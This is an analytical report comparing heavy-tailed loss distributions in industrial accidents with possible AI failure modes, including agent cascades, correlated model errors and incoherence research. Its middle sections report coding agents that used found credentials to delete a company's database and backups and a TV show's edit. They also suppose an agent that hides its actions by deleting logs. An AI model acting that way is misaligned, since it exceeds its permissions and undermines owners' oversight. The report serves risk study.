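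Accidents causing more than $20 million in damage now happen about once a year across the world's nuclear reactors, much less often per reactor than in the 1970s. If accidents become half as frequent and the severity distribution stays the same, disasters also become half as frequent, although they still cause the same share of the damage. A heavier tail doesn't necessarily mean more disasters per year, because there may be fewer accidents overall.

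Forecasts that combine accident frequency with severity are very uncertain. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, or 1.3% per year, if they assume their highest accident rate and heaviest tail. With their lowest rate and lighter tail, the yearly probability is 0.54%, and the chance reaches 50% after about 130 years.

### Other engineered systems

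Air crashes show how much an upper limit on losses can matter. Tseng, Lee and Li (2009), in *Heavy-Tailed Distributions in Fatal Traffic Accidents*, studied plane accidents from 1978 to 2007, excluding terrorist attacks. Between 5 and 200 deaths, α is 0.4 to 0.6, as low as in the nuclear record. Beyond 200 the curve drops quickly because aircraft have limited capacity. With α = 0.5 and a limit of 200, the average accident kills about 32 people and the median one about 15, and the worst of 600 accidents accounts for only about 1% of the deaths. A low exponent therefore implies that a few events dominate only if the limit is far above the typical loss.

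The shape of the aviation curve may come from the mix of aircraft sizes rather than from how planes fail. Tseng and colleagues simulated accidents in which every plane was equally likely to crash and the number of deaths was random, up to the plane's capacity. The simulation produced a similar curve, with α of 0.2 to 0.3, because there are many small aircraft and fewer large ones.

For blackouts, the answer depends on how one measures size and fits the curve. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examines 646 North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002, finds α of about 1, and concludes that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. At α = 1, though, each tenfold range of sizes contributes equally, so the conclusion holds only if "large" covers more of these ranges than "small". Hartmann and colleagues collected density exponents for the energy blackouts left undelivered.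 Subtracting one from these exponents gives α values of 0.3 to 1.0 for North America, about 0.6 for New Zealand, 0.7 for Europe and 0.8 for China.

Estimates of α are somewhat higher when severity is measured by the number of customers who lost power. According to *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018), published estimates for the United States run from 0.8 to 1.3, which leaves open whether the theoretical average is finite. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that it is, because values below 1 come from fitting the formula to all blackouts, including small ones that don't follow it, while methods that use only the largest blackouts give an α above 1. In more recent data, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) still finds a heavy tail, with the number of outages per event on a local grid approximately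 following a power law.

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), which compares errors in scientific measurement with failures in other complex systems, gives an exponent of 1.5 to 2 for power grids. That would mean a much thinner tail, but the range resembles the density exponents that Hartmann and colleagues collected. The difference may therefore come partly from not subtracting 1 to convert a density exponent to a tail exponent.

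Data breaches have some of the heaviest tails in the literature. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found α = 0.7 ± 0.1 for personal records lost per breach, regardless of the type or size of organisation. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) used more data and estimated that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Breaches of more than 50,000 records accounted for 7% of events in those years and about 99% of the records known to be lost.

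Almost 40% of the breaches on that list have no recorded size. Leaving them out does no harm if they are mostly small, but nobody can check whether they are. The tail also has a clear upper limit, at about 200 million records in 2015, which the study projected would rise by half within five years. Many breaches are thefts, in which the attacker looks for the most valuable data and adapts to defences, so these figures are weaker evidence about malfunctions than the nuclear or aviation figures.

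Two broader datasets give similar values of α. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, analysed 1,062 events from 1900 to 2013 that an international disaster database lists as miscellaneous accidents. For events with more than 100 deaths, α is about 0.8. Chen and Wang report a study of banks' operational losses, which come from failed procedures, systems and staff. Its estimates for eight lines of business range from 0.7 to 1.2. Six are below 1, but only two significantly so, which shows how hard it is to establish an infinite mean even with data from many banks.

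Fires have a thinner tail. Klar's estimates of α for 2,167 large fire insurance claims in Denmark range from 1.1 to 1.8. At 1.4, the value chosen in an earlier analysis, the average loss is finite and the costliest 1% of fires cause about 27% of the total loss. That is still far more than the 6% or so they would cause under an exponential distribution.

Klar also warns that all such estimates can be misleading, because standard tests on a sample as small as 40 losses can easily miss a tail that is thinner than a Pareto curve predicts. Such tests had found nothing wrong with a Pareto curve for 40 windstorm losses, with α between about 0.6 and 0.8. But the estimate of α rose to 1.26 when he used only the 15 largest losses, and to 2.89 when he used only the ten largest. On a true Pareto curve, it would have stayed roughly the same. The nuclear estimates since 1980 are less open to this problem,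 since they barely change as the threshold rises from $20 million to $1 billion.

Software errors have the thinnest tail in this group; Bailey gives them an α of 2 to 3. But this figure describes how often errors occur, and a rare bug can do far more damage than a common one. Data on the severity of AI errors are only beginning to appear. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the mistakes of 21 language models and found tails heavier than exponential in 17 of them, but a clean power law in none. Its scale had too few steps to show how far a tail extends.

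| System | Loss measured | α | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities, 1952–2009 | Dollars, above $30 million | 0.7 | Sornette and colleagues |
| Nuclear facilities since 1980 | Dollars, above $20 million | 0.5–0.6 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Aircraft, 1978–2007 | Deaths, from 5 to 200 | 0.4–0.6, then a sharp drop | Tseng and colleagues |
| Miscellaneous accidents, 1900–2013 | Deaths, above 100 | 0.8 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
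| Power grids, several countries | Energy not delivered | 0.3–1.0 | Hartmann and colleagues |
| Power grids, United States | Customers affected | 0.8–1.3 | *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* |
| Data breaches, 2007–2015 | Records, above 50,000 | 0.57 falling to 0.37, with an upper limit | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Banks' operations | Money | 0.7–1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Large fires in Denmark | Insurance claims | 1.1–1.8 | Klar |
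| Software | Frequency of errors | 2–3 | Bailey |

Researchers who study extreme events tend to choose fields that have had some, so the technologies in the table aren't a random sample. The table shows that heavy tails are common among large, closely studied systems, but not that most machines have them.

### Typical accidents and total harm

The typical failure is mostly harmless, even in the nuclear industry. Of the nuclear accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, half cost less than $77 million, about one two-thousandth of the cost of Fukushima. Many milder accidents fell below the $20 million threshold or were missing from the data. An engineer who has seen a dozen accidents is probably right to remember them as expensive nuisances.

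The description is wrong about total harm wherever losses have a heavy tail and no nearby limit. Few industries have invested more in safety margins than nuclear power, which puts several independent barriers between the fuel and the public. Yet its worst loss on record rose from $4.4 billion in 1955 to $8.2 billion in 1957, $32 billion in 1986 and $166 billion in 2011. If safety margins kept losses well below the scale of an industrial disaster, that figure should have levelled off with experience. Common, moderate accidents also caused only a small part of the damage, rather than most of it as the description implies.

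Other technologies fit the reassuring view better. Deaths in a plane crash level off at the number of seats, and losses from Danish fires are spread over many more events than losses from reactor accidents. For any technology, we therefore need to ask what stops a failure from growing and how far above the typical loss that limit lies. An airliner's limit is part of its design, while the limit for a data breach rises as organisations store more data.

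None of this supports the much stronger claim that malfunctions could threaten humanity as a whole. The largest loss in these records was a regional disaster, and extending a straight line on a graph far beyond the last data point involves a guess about physical limits that can't be checked against the data. The records do show that a run of mild accidents doesn't prove severe ones won't come. With α = 0.7, there is a two in three chance that none of a technology's first 50 accidents will exceed a thousand times the minimum loss, even though accidents that large will later cause most of the harm.

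## Whether the accident record applies to AI systems

A fault in a reactor or a power grid becomes a disaster only if something makes it grow. Whether losses from AI systems will be similarly heavy-tailed therefore depends on whether AI deployments also have features that make faults grow. None of the mechanisms below requires a system to pursue a goal.

### Faults that spread

When a power line fails, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which can overload and shut down in turn. Engineers call this a cascade. Something similar can happen among AI agents that rely on each other's work. Suppose a bookkeeping agent makes the only error, recording an order for 100 machines as an order for 1,000. A forecasting agent reads the ledger and predicts strong demand, a purchasing agent orders parts to meet it, and a treasury agent borrows money to pay for them.

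The size of a cascade depends on r, the average number of further failures each failure causes. If r is 0.5, the first failure causes half a failure on average, then a quarter, and so on. The average total, including the first failure, is 1/(1 − r), or 2. It rises to 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. In the simplest model, where each failure triggers others independently, fewer than one cascade in a billion exceeds 100 failures when r is 0.5. When r is 1, about one in 40 exceeds 1,000, and the sizes follow a power law with a very heavy tail. A system can therefore become dangerous because r rises, even if the number of initial faults does not.

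Power grids may drift toward that point. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a theory in which the pressure for efficiency keeps moving a grid closer to its limits, and risk builds up unseen until there is a massive blackout. Companies that use AI agents face a similar pressure, since every human check they remove saves time. But a purchase order is easier to cancel than an electrical overload is to stop, and someone may well notice that an order for 1,000 machines is too large. To estimate r for AI agents, researchers would have to trace errors from one agent to the next.

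Cascades are worst when nobody has time to interrupt them. *Limits of Predictability of Cascading Overload Failures in Spatially-Embedded Networks* (2017) notes that they spread through infrastructure too fast for operators to respond. The sociologist Charles Perrow called this lack of slack "tight coupling" and combined it with complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways their designers did not foresee. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US patient-safety site, Perrow believed that these two features can make a major accident almost inevitable over time, whatever precautions people take, and he called such accidents "normal".

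Suppose a payment agent resends any payment that the bank hasn't confirmed within a minute. At the end of the month, a second agent, which passes on the bank's confirmations, falls an hour behind. Neither agent has broken a rule, but together they pay every supplier about 60 times. If a clerk released the payments once a day, the same delay would do no harm.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy judged that AI models were complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change, and it has, because developers now run teams of agents that pass work to each other without waiting for a person.

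Perrow's theory can also make accidents look more inevitable than they were. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how a Patriot missile-defence system failed to stop a Scud missile that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers during the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot's software lost precision the longer it ran, much as rounding distorted the Vancouver stock index. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but the army doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it, so it gave the fix low priority. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but the cause was an ordinary, preventable systematic failure.

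### Backups that fail together

Redundancy protects against a fault only if the backup doesn't share it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* sets four conditions for a common-cause failure: two or more components fail or deteriorate, they do so close enough in time to endanger the job they do, the failures have a single cause, and they occur within the boundary analysts have drawn around the component. A bad batch of lubricant that seizes two pumps in the same week would be an example.

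*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) compares estimates of how often a failure in a redundant pair of parts at a US nuclear plant disables both. The estimate is 4.7% for data from 1980 to 1995 and between 1.7% and 4.1% for later datasets. Suppose two valves each fail once in 1,000 uses. If they failed independently, both would fail together once in a million uses. If 2.5% of failures disable both, they fail together about once in 20,000 uses, or 50 times as often.

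Identical copies of a program share all its faults, so some engineers have separate teams write different versions and use the output most versions agree on. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. On a million random inputs, 23 versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

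In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tested 48 programs, written with different models and in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Voting still helped considerably, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed.

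If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure. The 5,452 groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. Voting made failure less likely but did not make the remaining failures milder, because many programs had the same few bugs. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

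### A thousand copies

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents every day, and each has a 1% chance of failing that day, independently of the others. About 10 fail on a typical day, and 30 or more fail on only about one day in 5 million. Another company runs 1,000 copies of one agent, all with the same flaw. On 1% of days something triggers the flaw and all 1,000 fail, and on the other days none do.

Both companies average 10 failures a day. If each failure costs $1,000, both lose $10,000 a day on average. A reserve of $50,000 would protect the first company practically forever, but the second loses $1 million on its first bad day.

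Even a rare shared flaw matters. Suppose each agent fails independently 0.9% of the time, and a shared flaw disables all of them on 0.1% of days. The average is still about 10 failures a day, and almost every day looks like an ordinary day at the first company. But about once in three years, every agent fails at once. A 50-day trial would have a 95% chance of missing such a day.

The number of copies limits the damage from a shared flaw, unless their failures spread. Copies of a language model don't necessarily fail together, because they sample their outputs separately. This is why the best model in Mercor's accounting benchmark solved many tasks on some attempts but not on others. All 1,000 copies fail at once only if they all encounter the same problem, such as a faulty update or a new tax form that the model misreads.

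Using several different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

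The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Errors by different human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

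These tests examine models' answers to questions, some of which have a wrong answer that would tempt anyone. They don't measure how often different agents would take the same harmful action on the same day, but they are good evidence against treating a second model's approval as an independent check.

### Deleted data

An incident from 2026 shows how fast an agent can do damage with ordinary permissions. In April, Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that a coding agent had erased a company's database in nine seconds. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the company was a startup named PocketOS, and the agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus. During a routine task, the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. Nobody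 could have stepped in within nine seconds, and the backups were useless because the agent could reach them too.

In October, Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) described the reported loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* attributed the loss to an agent with access to the production server and reported that the agent erased months of work.

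Both incidents were serious for the organisations involved, but neither appears to have spread to others. It is also unclear from the press accounts what kind of failure occurred. An agent that uses a key it finds may be following a habit from its training or working around an obstacle to finish its task. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security products, so its list is useful for finding cases to investigate but not for estimating how often they happen.

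### Teams in which nobody checks

A company might put several agents on a task so that they catch each other's mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that this can make the result less safe even when all the agents are cooperative. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They were instructed to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

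Some AI agents worked alone to write programs that detect sepsis, while others worked in teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

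Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. They had another model read the records and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than its single agents. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these behaviours. The explanation fits the news task less well, because the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there in only one model.

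Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and give every agent a written safety specification. All the models came from Anthropic, and the impossible goals forced a trade-off, so the results don't show how often teams cause harm in ordinary use. The failures do resemble what Perrow called a normal accident, because each agent could do its assigned part properly while the whole program failed patients.

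### Designs that trade small failures for large ones

Good engineering can produce a heavy tail. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle simulated a forest where sparks land more often in some places than others, and a planner arranges firebreaks to save as many trees as possible. Fire sizes followed a power law, even though the pattern of sparks had a thin tail.

For example, suppose a forest covers 200 hectares, 90% of sparks land in its northern half, and firebreaks can divide it into 20 blocks. Each fire burns one block. With 20 equal blocks, every fire burns 10 hectares. The planner can reduce the average to 8 hectares by making 15 small blocks in the northern half and 5 large ones in the southern half. Most fires then burn under 7 hectares, but one in ten burns 20, twice as much as any fire would with equal blocks.

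The plan also depends on the sparks landing where the planner expects. If 90% of them start landing in the south, the average fire burns almost 19 hectares, much more than with equal blocks. Carlson and Doyle found the same sensitivity in their model, where a fire can also get through a single gap in a firebreak. They stress that the model doesn't represent any specific system. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* adds that planners can make a design more robust by putting more weight on avoiding total ruin.

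Developers of AI systems make a similar trade when they train and test mostly on common tasks. The resulting agent handles those tasks well, and its remaining failures come disproportionately from situations nobody prepared for. The size of those failures depends on what the agent can do in such situations. An agent with read-only access to files, for example, can fail in a strange situation without destroying anything.

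Putting out small fires can make wildfires worse in two ways. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* describes a "suppression bias", in which putting out mild fires leaves only those that burn under extreme conditions. This makes the average fire worse without necessarily adding any large ones. Unburnt vegetation also builds up and feeds later fires. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports that, in some models of power grids, repairs that prevent the smallest blackouts may similarly raise the risk of the largest. Researchers dispute how strong the buildup effect is in real forests. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* cites a study that found no long-term tendency for suppression to cause large fires.

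AI developers almost certainly produce the first effect, because they fix the errors they see most often. The second effect would require a run of good results to make a disaster more likely. That could happen if a company gave its bookkeeping agent more permissions and fewer checks after a year with few problems. It's plausible that managers would do this, but nothing in the model implies it.

### What the AI incident records contain

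The most direct way to find out how severe AI failures are would be to list them and plot the losses, as researchers have done for nuclear accidents. Several organisations keep such lists. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of incidents and potential dangers.

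*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses June 2026 data on 1,498 incidents from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which rates and classifies AI incidents. The largest category is malicious use by people, with 567 incidents. Failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves account for 314, and discrimination and toxic content for 243.

The tracker rates each incident for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. But the ratings only put incidents in order, as "minor", "moderate" and "severe" would, and estimating a tail requires amounts. Suppose five incidents above a $1 million threshold all have the top rating. The estimate of α is 1.4 if each cost $2 million, but 0.26 if they cost $2, $10, $50, $200 and $1,000 million.

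The lists are also far from a random sample. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) reports that 29 of 72 early reliability failures in the AI Incident Database, or 40%, involved death or injury. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of autonomous-vehicle incidents were rated negligible or minor, and only three were rated "substantial". These figures cover different incidents, but the difference in severity is probably due at least as much to how incidents were selected and rated as to the machines themselves.

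Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that a rising incident count can mean more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use. News-based lists also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. One entry can cover a single case or many thousands. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in 2025, they found 12 matching entries, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The tail of the distribution of event sizes depends heavily on whether an analyst treats those cases as one enormous event or as thousands of separate ones.

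The causes of incidents are even harder to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public information rarely identifies them precisely. Two car crashes might get the same code even though one car failed to detect braking and the other failed to understand a stop sign. Incident lists therefore can't reliably separate random, systematic and directed failures.

New laws may not help outside researchers much. The European Union requires reports of serious incidents for some AI systems but doesn't require the authorities to publish them. California's law covers only a few developers and the most serious events, and it doesn't require public disclosure either. For now, the records show that AI systems cause harm, but any value of α computed from them would mostly reflect how people collected and rated the incidents.

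### What intent adds to severity

If directed failures are worse than undirected ones, deliberate harm should be worse than accidental harm in the same system. In the forest with unequal blocks, an accidental fire burns 8 hectares on average. An arsonist who knows the plan can start every fire in the south and burn 20 hectares each time, which is also the most a single accidental fire can burn. An arsonist who lights all 20 blocks at once burns the whole forest, which would almost never happen by accident. Intent can therefore make the worst outcome typical and overcome limits that depend on failures happening separately.

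Deliberate crashes can kill about as many people as accidents do, or far more. In 2015, a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner and killed all 150 people aboard, which is within the range of ordinary accidents. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, most of whom were not aboard the four hijacked airliners. The number of seats limits deaths in most accidents, but it did not limit them when the hijackers used the planes as weapons. Tseng and colleagues excluded terrorist attacks from their crash data, so their curve reflects only the limit set by the number of seats.

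Two cases don't establish how much intent adds to the harm on average. Comparing negligent and malicious data breaches would be better, since both can expose the same databases, but the breach exponents in the previous section don't separate them. The MIT tracker's 567 malicious incidents and 314 system failures don't help either, because they show how many incidents occurred, not how severe they were, and the malice came from people, not the AI systems.

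An arsonist wants the fire itself, whereas an AI agent that moves customers' deposits to produce a good month-end figure steers only toward that figure and has no reason to make the loss larger than the target requires. Deliberate human harm is therefore closer to a worst case for directed failures than to a typical one. The comparison is more relevant if the harm itself helps the agent, for example because deleting the logs hides what it has done.

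### Industrial accidents as a reference class

Industrial accidents are worth learning from mainly because their size depends largely on how people connect, copy and supervise the parts, and much less on what the parts are made of. AI deployments clearly share one of the mechanisms, that many parts can fail in the same way, because one model can run in thousands of places and different models make similar mistakes. In the PocketOS case, the damage also happened quickly, and the same fault could reach the backups. Agents that run power grids or refineries would also carry the hazards of those industries. A company that looked only at average error rates would miss these risks.

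The numbers transfer much less well, and it would be a mistake to assume that AI failures have the same α as nuclear accidents, 0.7. A reactor holds enough radioactive material to contaminate a region, whereas an office agent can do only as much damage as its permissions and connections allow, and people can often restore a file or reverse a payment. AI systems also change within months, so no single design builds up a long record. Developers can fix every copy of a system at once, which no reactor operator can do, although a bad update reaches every copy just as quickly.

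The most serious objection to applying the accident record to AI systems is that in a directed failure the system adapts to safeguards, unlike a leaking pipe. The record can help estimate the risk of random and systematic failures, but it could badly understate the danger from directed ones. How much weight to give it depends on which kind of failure becomes more common as AI systems grow more capable.

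## The view that capable systems will fail incoherently

In an essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, which he called the hot mess theory. He was questioning an assumption often made by people who expect directed failures, that a smarter machine will also pursue its goals more single-mindedly. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, he wrote, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage their own plans.

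He saw the same thing in language models. When they behaved unexpectedly, they usually did something ill-conceived that depended on small details of the prompt or on chance, and almost never pursued a clear goal in place of their instructions. If more capable systems are like this, the harm they do will mostly resemble industrial accidents.

Sohl-Dickstein also thought that incoherent failures were less likely to surprise people. An AI that steadily pursued a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicted with human interests, whereas an incoherent one would misbehave at every stage of development. But frequent misbehaviour doesn't show how bad a failure can get. The nuclear industry had dozens of costly accidents before Chernobyl, and each cost less than a third as much as Chernobyl did.

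### Ranking intelligence and coherence

Neither intelligence nor coherence has an agreed measure, so Sohl-Dickstein relied on the judgement of 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four compiled a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence (one person did two of these jobs). The instructions described a coherent entity as one whose behaviour fits the pursuit of a single fixed goal and doesn't undermine itself. Nobody ranked the list by both qualities or knew the hypothesis.

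Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. AI models also ranked far lower for coherence than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been judging different things. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation for the result. In his account, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

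Even if the raters were right, a less coherent system isn't necessarily less dangerous. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub proposed asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein himself wrote that a system's effective capability is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a raw capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8. One with a raw capability of 100 that applies only 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30, so it is less coherent but more powerful.

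### Bias and variance

In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions about coherence with a measurement. They had a model attempt the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that is the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that differs between attempts. Statisticians often use this split to compare models trained on different samples of data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the trained model fixed and varied only the random sampling of its answers and, in some tests, the examples in its prompt. They defined *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same error and 1 if its errors have no consistent part.

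If a question has three options, A, B and C, we can write them as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). When A is correct, the error of an attempt is its squared distance from (1, 0, 0), which is 0 for A and 1 + 1 = 2 for B or C.

A model that always answers B has an error of 2. Its average answer, (0, 1, 0), is also at a squared distance of 2 from the correct answer, so all the error is bias and the error-incoherence is 0.

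Another model gives the correct answer, A, 40% of the time and answers B and C 30% of the time each. It is wrong 60% of the time, so its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.20. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the bias² term is the squared distance between that average and the correct answer, or 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and the average answer, or 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.66. The error-incoherence is therefore 0.66/1.20 = 0.55.

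For a set of questions, the researchers divided the total variance by the total error. Questions that the model always gets right therefore don't affect the score, and the questions it gets wrong most often affect it most.

### Longer work and less consistent errors

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. These models are now several generations old. The tests included benchmarks of graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench), as well as questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

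Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge tests, the researchers used ten prompts, each with a different set of examples, and drew three answers from each prompt. When they sampled 100 answers per question, they found that the overall estimates stabilize after about 30 answers, although 30 can still miss a rare response to a particular question.

For the software repairs, what was recorded was which of a task's tests each program passed. If a task has four tests and every program fails the same one, the error is 0.25, all of it bias. If each program instead fails one test at random, the error is still 0.25, but three quarters of it is variance.

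The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models worked longer. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model's reasoning was longer on average, and it rose with the number of actions in the software repairs. Open-ended safety questions have no single correct answer from which to measure bias, but answers to them also generally varied more when the reasoning was longer.

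Question difficulty could explain much of this, because models reason longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them. A commenter on the critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that this made the result trivial, since nobody would expect the pursuit of a wrong goal to increase with difficulty in the same way.

Hägele and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though both were about equally accurate. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. A short argument may support only one plausible answer to a question while longer arguments support several, and a model may reason for longer when it is undecided.

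The researchers also deliberately lengthened the models' reasoning by giving them a larger reasoning budget. This slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to find and correct mistakes. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of incoherence than a cause of it.

The case for expecting inconsistency is stronger for long sequences of actions, because small deviations add up unless something corrects them, and an agent often can't undo what it has done. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found this drift in all 11 families of frontier models it examined. Agents gradually departed from the sequence of tools that successful runs shared, and single early mistakes did not explain the failures. This conclusion depends on the assumption that differences between runs of the same task are due to chance. A model's runs varied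 less on tasks it always failed than on tasks it sometimes completed, which suggests that it lacked the ability to do the tasks it always failed and consistently took a wrong path.

It is less clear whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it did, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord found in 2025 that a constant risk explained the available data well, but concluded in 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. The paper argues that results from a set of different tasks can't show this. Suppose an agent has no risk of failure on half of its tasks and a high, constant risk on the other half. The runs that last longest without failure will mostly be on the easy tasks, so the risk will appear to decline even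 though it doesn't decline within any task. Researchers would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out whether the risk declines within each one.

### Averaging several attempts

If errors vary between attempts, averaging the attempts should reduce them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts.

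In the three-option example above, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance from 0.66 to 0.066 and leaves the bias² term at 0.54. The error falls from 1.20 to about 0.61, and error-incoherence falls from 0.55 to 0.11. Averaging more attempts can't reduce the error below 0.54.

This remedy works for questions but is often impractical for actions. A company can ask its bookkeeping agent ten times which supplier an invoice belongs to and take the most common answer, but it can't pay the invoice ten times and average the results. It could still compare several proposed payments before making one.

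### Do larger models make less consistent errors?

The evidence about model size is weaker than the evidence about length. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions and higher on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. In that group, error-incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

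*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes these results as mixed at best. It notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions, and dismisses the Qwen3 increase as noise. In a reply on the critique's discussion page, Sohl-Dickstein agreed that incoherence has a complex relationship with size. He put more weight on its relationship with length, and argued that smarter models will make less consistent errors because people will give them longer tasks.

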